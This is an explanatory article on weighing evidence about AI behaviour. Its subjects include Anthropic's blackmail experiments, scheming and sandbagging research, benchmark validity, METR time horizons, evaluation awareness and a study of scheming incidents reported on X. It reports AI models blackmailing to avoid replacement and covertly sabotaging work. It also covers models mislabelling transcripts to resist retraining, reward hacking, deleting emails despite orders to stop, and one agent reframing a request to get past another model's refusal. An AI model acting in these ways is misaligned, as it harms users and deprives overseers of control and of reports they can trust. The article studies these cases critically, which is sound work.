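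The ape-language projects began with great excitement. A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs, and on seeing a swan she signed "water bird". Then the psychologist Herb Terrace recorded every exchange between his own chimpanzee, Nim, and its trainers, counted the contents, and found that the trainers had been giving Nim cues without noticing. Nim's most famous "sentence" was a string of 16 signs begging for an orange. Summerfield and colleagues see four of the same weaknesses in research on AI scheming, though they stress that not every paper has all of them.

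They argue that much of the evidence is anecdotal, and that people share striking transcripts widely without any figure for how often such things happen. The TaskRabbit story is one of their examples. This criticism is fair to the May 2025 system card, which uses the word "often", but less fair to the June report, which gives a rate for each model.

They also object that many studies test no hypothesis and lack a proper control condition, so a more ordinary explanation remains possible. Anthropic's study does better than most on this count too, because its control runs show that the models don't blackmail people merely because they have the opportunity.

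Summerfield and colleagues' stronger objection is that the theory is weak. They see no agreed account of what would distinguish scheming from following instructions. If a model is told to recommend dessert A but also learns that dessert B is better, it may waver between the two. Nobody would find that threatening, but many alarming experiments have the same structure. In the blackmail study, the researchers gave the model a goal, put it under strong pressure and left it one effective option. Summerfield and colleagues conclude that the result reveals relatively little about how inclined models are to blackmail people, or how common it would be in the real world. Anthropic's researchers concede nearly all the facts behind this conclusion.

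The last objection is to language that overstates the findings. Summerfield and colleagues point to Anthropic's phrase that models were "willing to intentionally take potentially harmful actions in pursuit of their goals". They compare a model to an actor, who can play a gangster convincingly without wanting to hurt anyone, and whose performance doesn't predict how he behaves at home. The comparison is a good reason not to infer what a model wants, but it is less reassuring about what an agent might do. An agent that starts playing such a role while it controls a real mailbox sends a real threat, which is as bad for the recipient as one sent in earnest.

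### What the authors were trying to do

Anthropic said the study was meant as an early warning. The researchers wanted to find out what models could do under pressure before companies gave them more authority, while there was still time to prevent it. For that purpose, one example of a behaviour is enough, and they didn't need to measure how often it occurs under stated conditions. The post *Contrived evaluations are useful evaluations* defends the study on these grounds, since the study was never meant to show what models usually do, and also proposes measuring how long people need to draw a behaviour out of a model. With a measure like that, Lynch's "hundreds of prompts" would be a result in its own right, and researchers could check whether the next model took more prompts or fewer.

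Summerfield and colleagues anticipated this defence. They reply that a single case may be a fluke. A tennis player who wrongly calls a ball out may have cheated or just made a mistake, and only a repeated pattern can settle which. They add that people who accept weaker evidence because the stakes are high will end up confirming their own fears. Both replies are sound, but the blackmail behaviour recurred in dozens of runs, across several companies' models, and Anthropic published the study's code so that anyone can repeat the experiment.

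Another of their replies fits poorly with the results. They answer the argument that capability alone is dangerous by saying that a fully compliant model is less of a worry, because you can tell it what to do. But when the researchers told Opus 4 what to do, it disobeyed in 37% of runs.

Willison (2026) quotes an unnamed member of Anthropic's alignment-science team, who told the writer Gideon Lewis-Kraus that the blackmail exercise was meant to give the team "something to describe to policymakers", with results "visceral enough to land with people". That supports Sacks's suspicion that the team wanted attention, though it is only one employee's account. It is a reason to look hard at why the researchers chose this scenario, but it doesn't change how many of the 100 runs ended in blackmail.

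### What happened after 2025

The models in the study are now old, so the 96% figure may no longer hold. Anthropic addressed this in May 2026 in two versions of a report. In the short version, *Teaching Claude why*, the company says that every Claude model since Claude Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on the test and never blackmails. The longer version, *Teaching Claude Why* by Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), shows which model each figure belongs to.

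| Figure | Model | What the figure measures |
|---|---|---|
| 96% | Claude Opus 4 | Blackmail in the main scenario of 2025 |
| 22%, falling to 15% or 3% | Claude Sonnet 4, before and after extra training of two kinds | Average over three tests: blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime |
| 65%, falling to 19% | Experimental models | Blackmail, before and after training on documents and stories about well-behaved AI |
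| 0% | Claude Opus 4.5 | Anthropic's current set of tests for this kind of behaviour |

The 96%, 22% and 3% figures come from two models and two measurements, so they don't form a single trend, but someone who skims either version could easily write that Anthropic cut blackmail from 96% to 22% and then to 3%. Sonnet 4 scored 79% in the main 2025 scenario, and its 22% is an average over different tests.

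The drop from 15% to 3% depended on the kind of training examples used. Kutasov and colleagues first trained Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples in which an AI resisted a temptation much like the one in the test. This helped only a little. They reached 3% with examples in which the AI also explained why the tempting action would be wrong. They then achieved the same improvement with a far smaller set of examples in which the user faced the dilemma and the AI gave advice.

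Some of the zeros are weaker evidence than others. Anthropic had trained Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 on scenarios built to resemble the test, so their good scores may not carry over to other situations. Kutasov and colleagues report that Sonnet 4.5 still misbehaved much more often than Opus 4.5 in situations unlike its training. Opus 4.5 was not trained on such scenarios, so its score is stronger evidence of good behaviour, though Kutasov and colleagues decline to call it a guarantee of safety.

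Anthropic's accounts of Haiku 4.5 also differ slightly. The *Claude Haiku 4.5 System Card*, from October 2025, described the model's behaviour on these tests as "almost perfect", with a handful of bad cases, but by May 2026 Anthropic was reporting a perfect score. The 2025 tests also covered murder and framing someone for financial crimes, so the bad cases may not have involved blackmail. More importantly, Anthropic chose in 2025 not to publish the full results or count them as reassurance, because the model's output often included remarks that it was in a test. In its short 2026 post, Anthropic gives the perfect score without that warning, although it does say that its methods can't rule out other dangerous behaviour.

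Newspapers were more interested in why Claude resorted to blackmail. Kutasov and colleagues hypothesize that Claude 4's safety training was mostly chat, with almost no examples of agents using tools, so the model fell back on what it had learned from ordinary text, including science fiction. In a related test, Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI in the scenario wasn't named Claude, and training on stories about decent AIs made models behave better. Both results fit the hypothesis, but neither shows that science fiction was the source. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude learned to blackmail by reading stories about evil AI* (2026) makes the explanation sound settled. Further down, the article does point out that 96% is not a real-world rate.

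The most recent follow-up, *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026), describes four failures other than blackmail in simulations: covertly changing code, helping a user hide fraud, deliberately mislabelling transcripts, and coaching people to disclose confidential information. It contains no new blackmail rate for these models. Blackmail appears only in a side case, where Gemini 3.1 Pro helps a user blackmail a fellow board member.

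For the first of these failures, the researchers placed each model in a fictional AI laboratory where its colleagues had decided to go ahead with an experiment despite its objection. They measured whether the model secretly altered the work while presenting it as normal, altered it without permission but told the team, refused, or did as it was told. They ran the test 20 times on each of 12 models, and GPT-5.5, one of the 12, also classified the results. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered in 19 of its 20 runs, 11 times covertly. Kimi K2.6 interfered covertly once. The other ten models, five of them Claude models, never interfered covertly in 200 runs, though all ten sometimes interfered openly.

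The Claude models did much worse on labelling. Lynch and colleagues asked them to record whether another AI had followed its instructions, in cases where it had plainly refused on ethical grounds. When the prompt included a warning that an honest label would train future models out of such refusals, Claude Opus 4.8 gave the wrong label in 74.4% of 90 attempts. When the researchers reversed the warning, it gave the wrong label 3.3% of the time. A perfect score on blackmail is therefore little evidence of how a model will behave in other situations where its instructions conflict with what it has learned to favour. The result doesn't show that Claude is worse than its rivals, because the researchers picked cases involving values that Claude models tend to show.

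### What 20 runs can show

Gemini 3.1 Pro had 11 covert cases in 20 runs, a rate of 55%. Another 20 runs might have produced 9 cases or 14. The true rate is the share of covert cases in an endless series of runs, and a confidence interval is a range of true rates that fit the result reasonably well. A 95% interval comes from a method that captures the true rate in about 95 out of 100 experiments.

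The simplest 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the observed share, p̂. The standard error is √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n), where n is the number of runs. This method fails when the count is zero, because the standard error is then zero too. After 20 clean runs, the interval would be 0% to 0%, even though 20 runs can't rule out that the model sometimes misbehaves.

Lynch and colleagues use the Wilson interval, which avoids the problem by starting from the possible true rates. It takes each possible rate p in turn and keeps it if the observed share lies within 1.96 of the standard errors that p itself would produce:

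|p̂ − p| ≤ 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

Solving this for p gives the two ends of the interval, with z standing for 1.96:

(p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

For 11 cases in 20 runs, this comes to (0.646 ± 0.238) / 1.192, or about 34% to 74%. Gemini 3.1 Pro might therefore sabotage the work covertly in a third of such runs or in nearly three quarters of them. (The bars that Lynch and colleagues draw on their chart are for covert and open interference together. For Gemini 3.1 Pro's 19 cases, the formula gives 76% to 99%.)

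With no cases, the lower end is 0% and the upper end simplifies to z²/(n + z²). For 20 runs, that is 3.84/23.84, or about 16%, so a model with a clean record in this test might still misbehave in about one run out of six. A direct calculation supports this. A model that sabotaged its work in 5% of runs would have a 0.95²⁰, or 36%, chance of getting through 20 runs without a single case.

Kimi K2.6's one case in 20 gives an interval of about 1% to 24%. This is entirely below Gemini 3.1 Pro's interval, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference between the two. But it overlaps heavily with the interval for zero cases in 20, so these results don't show whether Kimi K2.6 is worse than the ten models with no covert cases. Pooling those ten models would give 0 in 200 and an upper end below 2%, but this assumes that they all share one true rate, which is hard to believe of models from several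 companies.

The 2025 study had 100 runs per model, so its confidence intervals are narrower. Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in 96 runs, which puts its blackmail rate between about 90% and 98%. Llama 4 Maverick never did, which puts its rate between 0% and about 4%.

### A rate in a test and a rate in use

Even if Anthropic had run the scenario a million times and found that Opus 4's true blackmail rate in it was exactly 96%, that rate wouldn't measure how often Opus 4 blackmailed people in ordinary use.

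Calculating the rate of blackmail in real use requires multiplying how often each kind of situation comes up by how often the model blackmails someone in it, then adding up the results over all situations. The experiment measured only the second quantity, and only in one situation, which the researchers chose because the rate there was high. If an email agent were in Alex's position once in a million working sessions, a rate of 96% would produce about one case of blackmail per million sessions, while once in a thousand would mean about one case per thousand. These frequencies are invented, and more runs of the same test would not show which is closer to the real one.

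A low blackmail rate can mislead in the same way. Llama 4 Maverick's rate rose from 0% to 12% after a small change to a prompt that the researchers had developed on Claude. Lynch and colleagues warn that a model in their tests may have a low rate only because nobody found the version of the scenario in which it would blackmail someone.

Lynch suggested in his 2025 post that nobody had seen such blackmail in practice because agents had so few permissions. Many could read email but not send it, or needed a person to approve their actions. If he is right, the absence of cases in those years is partly due to these restrictions, and it will become less reassuring as companies lift them. Lynch and colleagues already cite one real incident as a warning sign. An agent known as MJ Rathbun published a personal attack on a programmer who had rejected its code.

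### The two versions, restated

Atkins's alarming version would still have a good deal of force without the break-ins and the word "every". In a 2025 experiment, 15 of 16 leading AI models blackmailed a fictional executive at least some of the time when the researchers made blackmail look like the only way to avoid replacement and protect an assigned goal. Two of the models did so in 96% of runs. Most of the models still did it at least occasionally when they faced the threat of replacement but had no assigned goal.

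To be accurate, the dismissive version would have to replace "over 200" with "hundreds" and include the later results. Anthropic's researchers tried hundreds of prompts to find a scenario in which Claude would blackmail someone, so their rates don't show how often this happens in actual use. When they published, they knew of no real case. But the same prompts also led most other developers' models to blackmail, and telling Claude Opus 4 not to do it only reduced the rate to 37%. Anthropic reports that its models since Claude Haiku 4.5 no longer blackmail anyone in this test, though at least one of them often recognised that it was being tested.

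## What does a test score show about what a model can do?

Anthropic's perfect score on blackmail shows how its models behave in one test, but readers can easily mistake it for a fact about the models in general. They can make the same mistake with scores for ability. Developers compare models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, and a company whose model answers hard science questions may announce that the model reasons like a scientist.

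*Validating Claims About AI* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025), a Stanford guide for policymakers, suggests three questions to ask about such announcements: what exactly is the company claiming, what did it test, and do the two match?

The answer to the last question depends on validity, the degree to which evidence and theory support a particular reading of a test score. The same score can support one claim and fail to support another, so a test isn't valid or invalid in itself. The research paper behind the guide, *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025), gives the example of a system that solves problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. This is much stronger evidence that the system can answer textbook algebra questions than that it has reached the mathematical reasoning of a human expert, which also takes common sense and adaptability.

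Nobody can measure reasoning directly. Salaudeen and colleagues call such an abstract quality a construct, and anyone who makes a claim about a construct has to explain why the things they measured are good signs of it. A claim about accuracy on a given textbook's questions needs no such explanation, since a tester can count the right answers.

### What a science test supports

The guide's main example is GPQA, a benchmark of 448 graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Experts with doctorates get only 65% of them right. Some developers have cited high GPQA scores as evidence of graduate-level "scientific reasoning".

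The table lists the five kinds of validity the guide covers and what each would require for GPQA to support a claim about general reasoning.

| Kind of validity | Question to ask | What the claim about general reasoning would need |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Does the test cover all the relevant cases? | Questions that call for many different types of reasoning |
| Criterion | Do the scores agree with an established measure, or predict one? | A comparison with established tests of reasoning |
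| Construct | Does the test measure the quality it is meant to measure, and nothing else? | Evidence that multiple-choice answers reflect deeper analysis, not only knowledge or exam technique |
| External | Does the result hold in other settings? | Good results outside science, for example on logic puzzles or in philosophy |
| Consequential | What happens when people interpret and use the score? | Guidance that stops readers from assuming expertise the model may not have |

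Salaudeen and colleagues judge three claims against this list. They find that GPQA mostly supports the claim that a high-scoring model can answer graduate-level multiple-choice questions in the three sciences. A claim about specialised science in general needs more evidence, such as questions from medicine and engineering, and questions that require written answers. They consider the claim about general reasoning largely unsupported.

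If a model got 65% of the 448 questions right, the 95% confidence interval would extend only about four points either side. The score is already fairly precise, so adding more questions of the same kind wouldn't resolve the doubt about what it measures. A score above 65% also doesn't show that a model outperforms scientists at their work, since scientists spend little of their time answering multiple-choice questions.

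The researchers call the scoring behind their three verdicts subjective, and another reader might judge the second claim more favourably. But the method also guards against dismissing a benchmark too quickly, because a test that provides little evidence about reasoning may still be good evidence for a narrower claim.

The same questions apply to safety. Suppose a developer counts how often its model gives harmful answers to a set of medical questions. A low count is evidence about how the model answers that set, but it supports the claim that the model is trustworthy only if the set covers the harms that matter and patients ask similar questions.

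### What "16 hours" measures

The often-quoted claim that an AI model can work alone for 16 hours misdescribes a measurement by METR, the organisation that grew out of the team behind the TaskRabbit test.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task, in human expert time, at which the model should succeed half the time. METR says this measures how difficult a task is for a person, not how long an agent can act on its own. An agent that succeeds is typically several times faster than the expert.

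METR gets the figure in three stages. It first pays skilled professionals to attempt most of its tasks, and takes an average of the times of those who succeed. The tasks are mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Then it runs each model six times on every task. Finally, it fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the length of the task. One way to write such a curve is

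chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the time the task takes a person, h is the 50% horizon, and β determines how fast success falls off as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half. The same curve gives a horizon for any other level of reliability. If β were 0.8 (an invented value), a model with a 50% horizon of 16 hours would have an 80% horizon of only about 2.8 hours. Someone who wants to hand work to an agent and not check it should care more about the second number.

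METR (2026) explains that the curve used to calculate the 80% horizon has too few adjustable parameters to fit its top and bottom separately. A model that improved on tasks it usually fails could therefore get a lower 80% horizon without getting any worse at easier tasks.

A 50% chance of success is an average across tasks, and the chance on any one task can be much higher or lower. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

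### How firm the 16 hours are

The 16-hour figure is for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which METR tested in March 2026. According to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*, the estimate was "at least" 16 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 8.5 to 55 hours.

The interval is so wide largely because METR has few tasks that are long enough. In January, METR (2026) enlarged its collection from 170 to 228 tasks, and the number that take a person eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. Even fewer can take a person more than 16 hours, and METR now warns that measurements above that length are unreliable with these tasks.

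The lengths of the tasks are uncertain too. METR (2026) estimated in March that correcting for this might reduce the 50% horizons of the most capable models by about 30%, though it could not rule out no reduction or one as large as 60%. A 30% reduction would shorten a 16-hour horizon to about 11 hours.

Developers may also train their models on the kinds of task METR uses. *How to game the METR plot*, a critique of the earlier, smaller collection, points out that most tasks in the range that mattered were cybersecurity challenges and machine-learning exercises, which AI companies have commercial reasons to train for. That range had only 14 tasks, so one or two extra successes could raise a model's horizon considerably. Without accusing the companies of aiming at METR's chart, the critique argues that progress on such tasks may not carry over to other work, which is a doubt about external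 validity.

Cheating can affect a score more than any of this. METR uses AI models, keyword searches and human reviewers to check its runs for reward hacking, and must then decide how to score the runs in which a model exploited a loophole. In June 2026, its result for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or over 270 hours, depending on how it treated the cheating. METR did not consider these figures robust.

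Neither extreme way of scoring is clearly right. Counting a run with cheating as a failure may be too harsh, because the model might have done the task honestly if the loophole had been closed, while counting it as a success credits the model with work it didn't do. The highest value here is more than 23 times the lowest, and a confidence interval wouldn't reveal that gap because it reflects chance variation under one scoring rule. The two larger values are also far above 16 hours, the point at which METR's measurements become unreliable.

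The evidence suggests that an early Claude Mythos Preview would succeed about half the time at well-defined technical tasks that take a skilled person many hours, probably between 8.5 and 55. That is still a remarkable ability, and much of the uncertainty is about how far the true task length exceeds 16 hours.

### From test tasks to real work

METR warns that a time horizon of eight hours wouldn't mean that AI could do any job for eight hours. The people it times are new to each task, like a freelancer, and someone who knew the project would often be faster. Its tasks also have clear instructions and results a computer can check, whereas most jobs involve other people and vaguer goals.

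OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that in October 2026 its agents succeeded at 46% of tasks in the company's own research work that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, success rose from 13% to 35%. Success also varied widely by type of work. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that serve models to users.

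Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that data of this kind show METR's chart and the forecasts built on it badly overstate what AI can do in real research. The gap is large. A model from March reached a 50% success rate on METR's tasks at 16 hours or more, while OpenAI's agents, seven months later, fell just short of 50% on tasks of two to four hours. But the two sets of hours may not be equivalent, because an OpenAI researcher who knows the code could finish in three hours what would take METR's freelancers much longer. OpenAI's success rates are also estimates, and they come from one company. The comparison is a strong argument against applying METR's hours to office work, but a weaker one against METR's measurements, which were never meant to describe that work.

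A small test at Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, supports the same conclusion. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that Epoch gave six models tasks from its own staff's work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, even though two of them had the highest scores on Epoch's own index of AI capabilities.

METR has since tried to measure some of what its earlier tasks left out. Its November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), covers abilities that could speed up AI research. The full title adds that these are "getting harder to measure". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that METR added much longer tasks and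 more open-ended ones. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the evaluations useful. In another, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Anyone who comes across the 16-hour figure today should compare it with this update, which used a different set of tasks.

### Faulty questions and helpful software

Some scores mislead because the test contains mistakes. SWE-bench Verified, which was long a standard measure of coding ability, uses automatic checks to decide whether a model has fixed each of 500 real software problems. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 of the problems, chosen because models often failed them. In at least 59.4% of these, the checks were flawed and rejected correct solutions. The audit also found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training.

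The 59% covers only the problems OpenAI picked as most likely to be faulty, not the whole benchmark. It amounts to about 82 problems, or 16% of the full set, which is still enough to distort comparisons. If the flawed checks rejected every correct answer to those 82 problems, a model that solved everything properly would score only about 84%. A model with a higher score might have remembered the expected answers instead of working them out. The final score doesn't show how much flawed checks lowered it or how much prior exposure to the problems raised it.

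Other scores mislead because they depend on software as well as the model. To take a test with many steps, a model needs a harness, the software that passes it information, carries out its actions and manages what it remembers. On 3 September 2026, the day OpenAI began to release GPT-6 Astra, the ARC Prize Foundation published two scores for it on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar interactive puzzles. Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness, which is the same for every company's model, and 99.9% with a harness that used memory-management features designed by OpenAI.

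Both scores are correct. The lower one is right for comparing Astra with a rival, because only the model differs between their tests. The higher one better shows what a customer could achieve with Astra and OpenAI's software together. Comparing Astra's 99.9% with another model's score on the standard harness would credit Astra with an advantage that came partly from the software. Someone who saw 62.7% one day and 99.9% the next might also think the model had improved, although the foundation published both scores on the same day.

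### Why a low score may understate ability

The standard harness also made Astra look less able than it could be, which is a common risk. A model can fail because its instructions were unclear, it lacked a suitable tool, or it ran out of time. METR therefore first tries a new model on a small set of practice tasks, which it uses to choose a harness and fix failures unrelated to ability. It then runs the main test on different tasks, and afterwards checks whether the model's text budget was large enough.

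A genuine success on a difficult task is therefore stronger evidence about a model's ability than a failure. This matters most for claims that a model is harmless because it lacks some dangerous skill. A reader can ask how hard the testers tried to get the model to show the skill, and whether anyone with more time or better tools has tried since.

A model might also do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. In April 2025, OpenAI added sandbagging to the risks it studies, along with attempts by a model to undermine its safeguards. Sandbagging is most worrying in tests of dangerous abilities, because developers use the results to decide which safeguards a model needs before release. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, notes that such tests treat the model like a person sitting an exam, but the results show what the model can do only if it tries.

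Sandbagging is hard to tell from ordinary failure. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi noticed that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 models did slightly worse than their predecessor on some biology tests, and wondered whether the new models were holding back. He admits that his suspicion comes more from a general worry than from the scores. Chance or a change in training can easily cause a small drop. The evidence would be stronger if a model did badly on questions about dangerous biology but well on harmless questions of the same difficulty, or if its score rose sharply once it had a reason to try.

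### When the model recognises the test

A model could sandbag selectively only if it recognised which tests to fail. This evaluation awareness is just as much of a problem for tests of behaviour, where a good result is supposed to be reassuring.

*Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, a collaboration with OpenAI, trained two models not to act covertly and then measured how often they still did so in 26 tests. The rate fell from 13.0% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. The training had targeted only one type of covert behaviour, so the improvement seemed to have spread to others. But the models also said more often that they were being tested, with the rate rising from 2.3% to 4.5% for o3 and from 0.9% to 5.5% for o4-mini.

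The researchers think that awareness of being tested probably explains part of the improvement. The Decoder reports that covert actions became more frequent when they removed remarks about being tested from a model's written reasoning, and rarer when they added such remarks. This suggests that the awareness influenced the behaviour.

The model's stated awareness of being tested can't explain the whole improvement, though. Even if o3 would have acted covertly in all of the 4.5% of cases where it mentioned a test, that would account for only about a third of the 12.6-point fall. The rest could come from a real change in behaviour, or from awareness that the model never stated.

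The post in which peralice compared two versions of Claude gives another reason to be cautious about good results. On a benchmark of tempting shortcuts, Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs, against about 30% for the next-best model, Opus 5.5, and its answers looked almost unbelievably honest. But when peralice read some of the runs that the automatic grader had marked as cheating, the grader was right. Fable had claimed that its solutions used slightly different numbers from the ones in its code. It had also exploited a weakness in an ordinary coding test that nobody had designed as a trap. Tentatively, peralice thinks Fable lies and exploits weak grading about as much as Opus 5.5 does, and has mainly become better at avoiding recognisable traps.

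*Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of their US counterparts within a few months. For example, the reasoning of DeepSeek's V4 Pro included a remark that its scenario was probably fictional. A remark like that shows that a model recognized a test, but to show that it games the test, researchers also need to find that it behaves differently when it doesn't suspect one.

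### Tracing OpenAI's "admission"

In early December 2026, several outlets reported that OpenAI's newer models increasingly detect when they are being tested. Infobae's headline says that OpenAI "admitted" this and that the models adjust their answers. The reports trace back to OpenAI's post *How we measure alignment* (3 December 2026), which describes how the company checks whether its models behave as intended. The post takes its figures from the study by Hsu and Arnesen from a month earlier.

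The six models in that study behaved better in real use than in tests, though most readers of the headline would probably assume that they behave well only when tested. The post warns that evaluation awareness could bias the company's estimates of misbehaviour in either direction.

According to Infobae, in 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases the models mentioned in their reasoning that they were being tested. They mistakenly said the same in 4.6% to 23.5% of comparable cases from real use. Hsu and Arnesen add that the gap between test and real use was largest for the models that most often guessed the test's purpose wrongly. OpenAI acknowledges elsewhere that such awareness has already influenced alignment tests. Because the gap varies between models, OpenAI can't correct its safety scores by subtracting a fixed amount.

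More realistic tests help only for a time. OpenAI says that each generation of models is better at noticing inconsistent replies from simulated tools, artificial data, and obstacles that seem planted to provoke a reaction. A newer model may therefore recognize a test that its predecessor took for real use. Models can recognize even simulations built from real conversations if the simulated tools reply inconsistently.

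Thezvi quotes OpenAI's system card, which reports more signs of evaluation awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra, and draws the stronger conclusion that it is safe to assume future versions will always know when they are being tested, unless OpenAI changes course. An increase in these signs doesn't establish that, and a model that suspects a test in nearly a quarter of real cases can't reliably tell tests from real use. But the trend is a good reason to give less weight to a clean safety record in tests alone, particularly for the newest models.

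OpenAI therefore combines its fixed tests with two other methods. It monitors models during training and in use, including use by its own staff, and it gives AI agents a large computing budget to search for failures. According to Infobae, these agents found models that had used other people's credentials to finish a task, removed checks that were in their way, or invented records without telling the user. Because the agents were looking for failures, findings like these show that such failures happen but not how often.

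## What do incidents and user reports show?

Even a realistic test leaves some doubt about whether a model would behave the same way outside the test. Incidents and user reports can help because they describe events that no researcher arranged. They are also less affected by evaluation awareness, since most people who use a model aren't testing it.

Incidents usually lack a denominator, the number of occasions on which the event could have happened. If ten users report that an agent deleted their files, that might be ten cases in a hundred sessions or in a hundred million. Incidents also lack a control, a comparable situation without the suspected cause, so it is hard to say why the event happened. The record is often incomplete too. A user may post a screenshot of an agent's confession but not the instructions that came before it.

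### The fivefold rise in "scheming"

In March 2026, news outlets began reporting a study's claim that AI "scheming" had risen nearly fivefold in six months. Common Dreams wrote of nearly 700 incidents of scheming, and MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *AI Systems Show Rising Tendency to Ignore Instructions, Study Finds* said the researchers had analysed over 18,000 transcripts. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, also lists the story in its incident monitor. Its entry, *AI Chatbots Increasingly Disobey Instructions and Cause Real-World Harm* (2026), is an AI-generated summary of news about the same study, although it looks like official confirmation.

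The study is *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026), from the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank, with funding from AISI. It covers 183,420 posts on X (formerly Twitter) from 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026, about ten times the figure in the MIT publication.

The study considered only posts that mentioned AI, contained a word suggesting scheming or alarm, and included an image or a link to a shared chat. The search words ranged from "sandbag" and "exfiltrate" to "omg" and "skynet", so the researchers expected many irrelevant matches and removed them in stages.

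| Stage | Number left |
|---|---|
| Posts that matched the search | 3,391,950 |
| Posts that passed a quick screening by an AI model | 183,420 |
| Posts that Claude Opus 4.6 scored at 5 or more out of 9 | 895 |
| Separate incidents, after merging posts about the same event | 698 |

Claude scored the posts under instructions to give zero to those without a transcript or screenshot, to exclude or mark down jokes, advertising and deliberate misuse, and to assume an ordinary error when in doubt. A score of 5 meant clear evidence of behaviour that looked misaligned or covert, but the evidence was partial, the behaviour was minor, or the source was a little doubtful. Of the 698 incidents, 516 scored exactly 5.

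Shaffer Shane and colleagues call these incidents "scheming-related", a category that includes scheming as well as agents that were only covert or only misaligned. One agent, recorded as a case of misalignment, deleted or archived hundreds of a user's emails while ignoring repeated orders to stop. In a case closer to scheming, Google's Gemini refused to transcribe a video, so the coding agent Claude Code presented the job as help for people with hearing impairments, and Gemini complied.

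The researchers checked Claude's scoring on 52 posts that two experts also scored by hand. They measured agreement with weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement, and which penalises large disagreements more than small ones. The experts reached 0.70 with each other, and Claude reached 0.77 with their consensus. That is a good result, but the researchers used the same 52 posts to choose Claude from nine models, which may make its score slightly too high.

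The harder problem is that real cases are rare in the data. Only about one screened post in 200 scored 5 or more. If Claude had wrongly given such a score to one post in 500, about 367 of the 895 cases, or two fifths, would be false. A check on 52 posts is too small to detect an error rate that low. The researchers read many incidents themselves, but they concentrated on the highest scores and on behaviours of special interest.

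Merging duplicates also mattered, because 112 of the posts were about the deleted emails alone. A few duplicates seem to remain. The study's appendix lists five posts about Replit, a coding tool, as five incidents, but one is a later report of a database deletion already on the list, another follows up on a listed codebase wipe, and a third rounds up several stories. The database deletion also seems to be the one that made news in July 2025, before the study period began. These errors hardly affect a total of 698, but they show that the study dates incidents by when people posted about them.

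### Growth in reports, use and attention

The fivefold figure compares the first 32 days, with 65 incidents, with the last 32, with 319. To see what such a rise can mean, it helps to split the number of reports into three factors:

reports = number of uses × chance of misbehaviour per use × chance that the user posts about it

Suppose that reports rise fivefold while agent use rises fourfold. If users are as likely to post about misbehaviour as before, the rate of misbehaviour per use rises by 25% (5/4 = 1.25). If use rises sixfold instead, the rate falls by about 17%. If use rises fourfold but users also become 25% more likely to post about misbehaviour, the rate doesn't change. These growth figures for use and posting are invented, because nobody outside the AI companies has the real ones.

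Shaffer Shane and colleagues compared the growth in incidents with two measures of attention. Over the same period, posts that passed the first screening rose 1.7-fold and posts combining AI with a negative reaction rose 1.3-fold, while incidents rose fivefold. This also partly addresses the worry about false cases. If Claude had misjudged a constant share of the screened posts, the false cases would have grown only 1.7-fold. They could inflate the total of 698 but would not by themselves produce a fivefold rise.

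The comparison is much weaker evidence about use. A person can talk about AI as much as ever while handing over far more work to agents, and several popular agent products came out during those months, including the open-source OpenClaw. As people gave agents access to their files and email, agents could delete more, and users had more incidents to record. The researchers name wider use, more capable models, changed reporting habits and changed propensities as possible causes, and they don't claim to know how much each contributed. The MIT publication's headline refers to a "rising tendency", which attributes the increase to changed propensities.

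They also argue that the true rate of such behaviour is almost certainly higher than their data suggest, because many users never post and many companies forbid them to. Under-reporting probably means the total number of cases is higher, but it doesn't show the rate, which could still be tiny if people use agents billions of times.

The researchers compare their method to the UK's Yellow Card scheme, through which patients report suspected side effects of medicines. A doctor wouldn't use such reports to calculate how often a drug causes a rash, but a sudden cluster is a good reason to investigate. On that view, the study is valuable because it found behaviour outside the laboratory that researchers had mostly seen in experiments, including agents that faked results and agents that got round restrictions on their access. Most of the harm was minor or reversible. The more severe cases, such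 as an agent that deleted the computer systems holding two and a half years of students' work, were hard to distinguish from incompetence.

### An agent with an unknown owner

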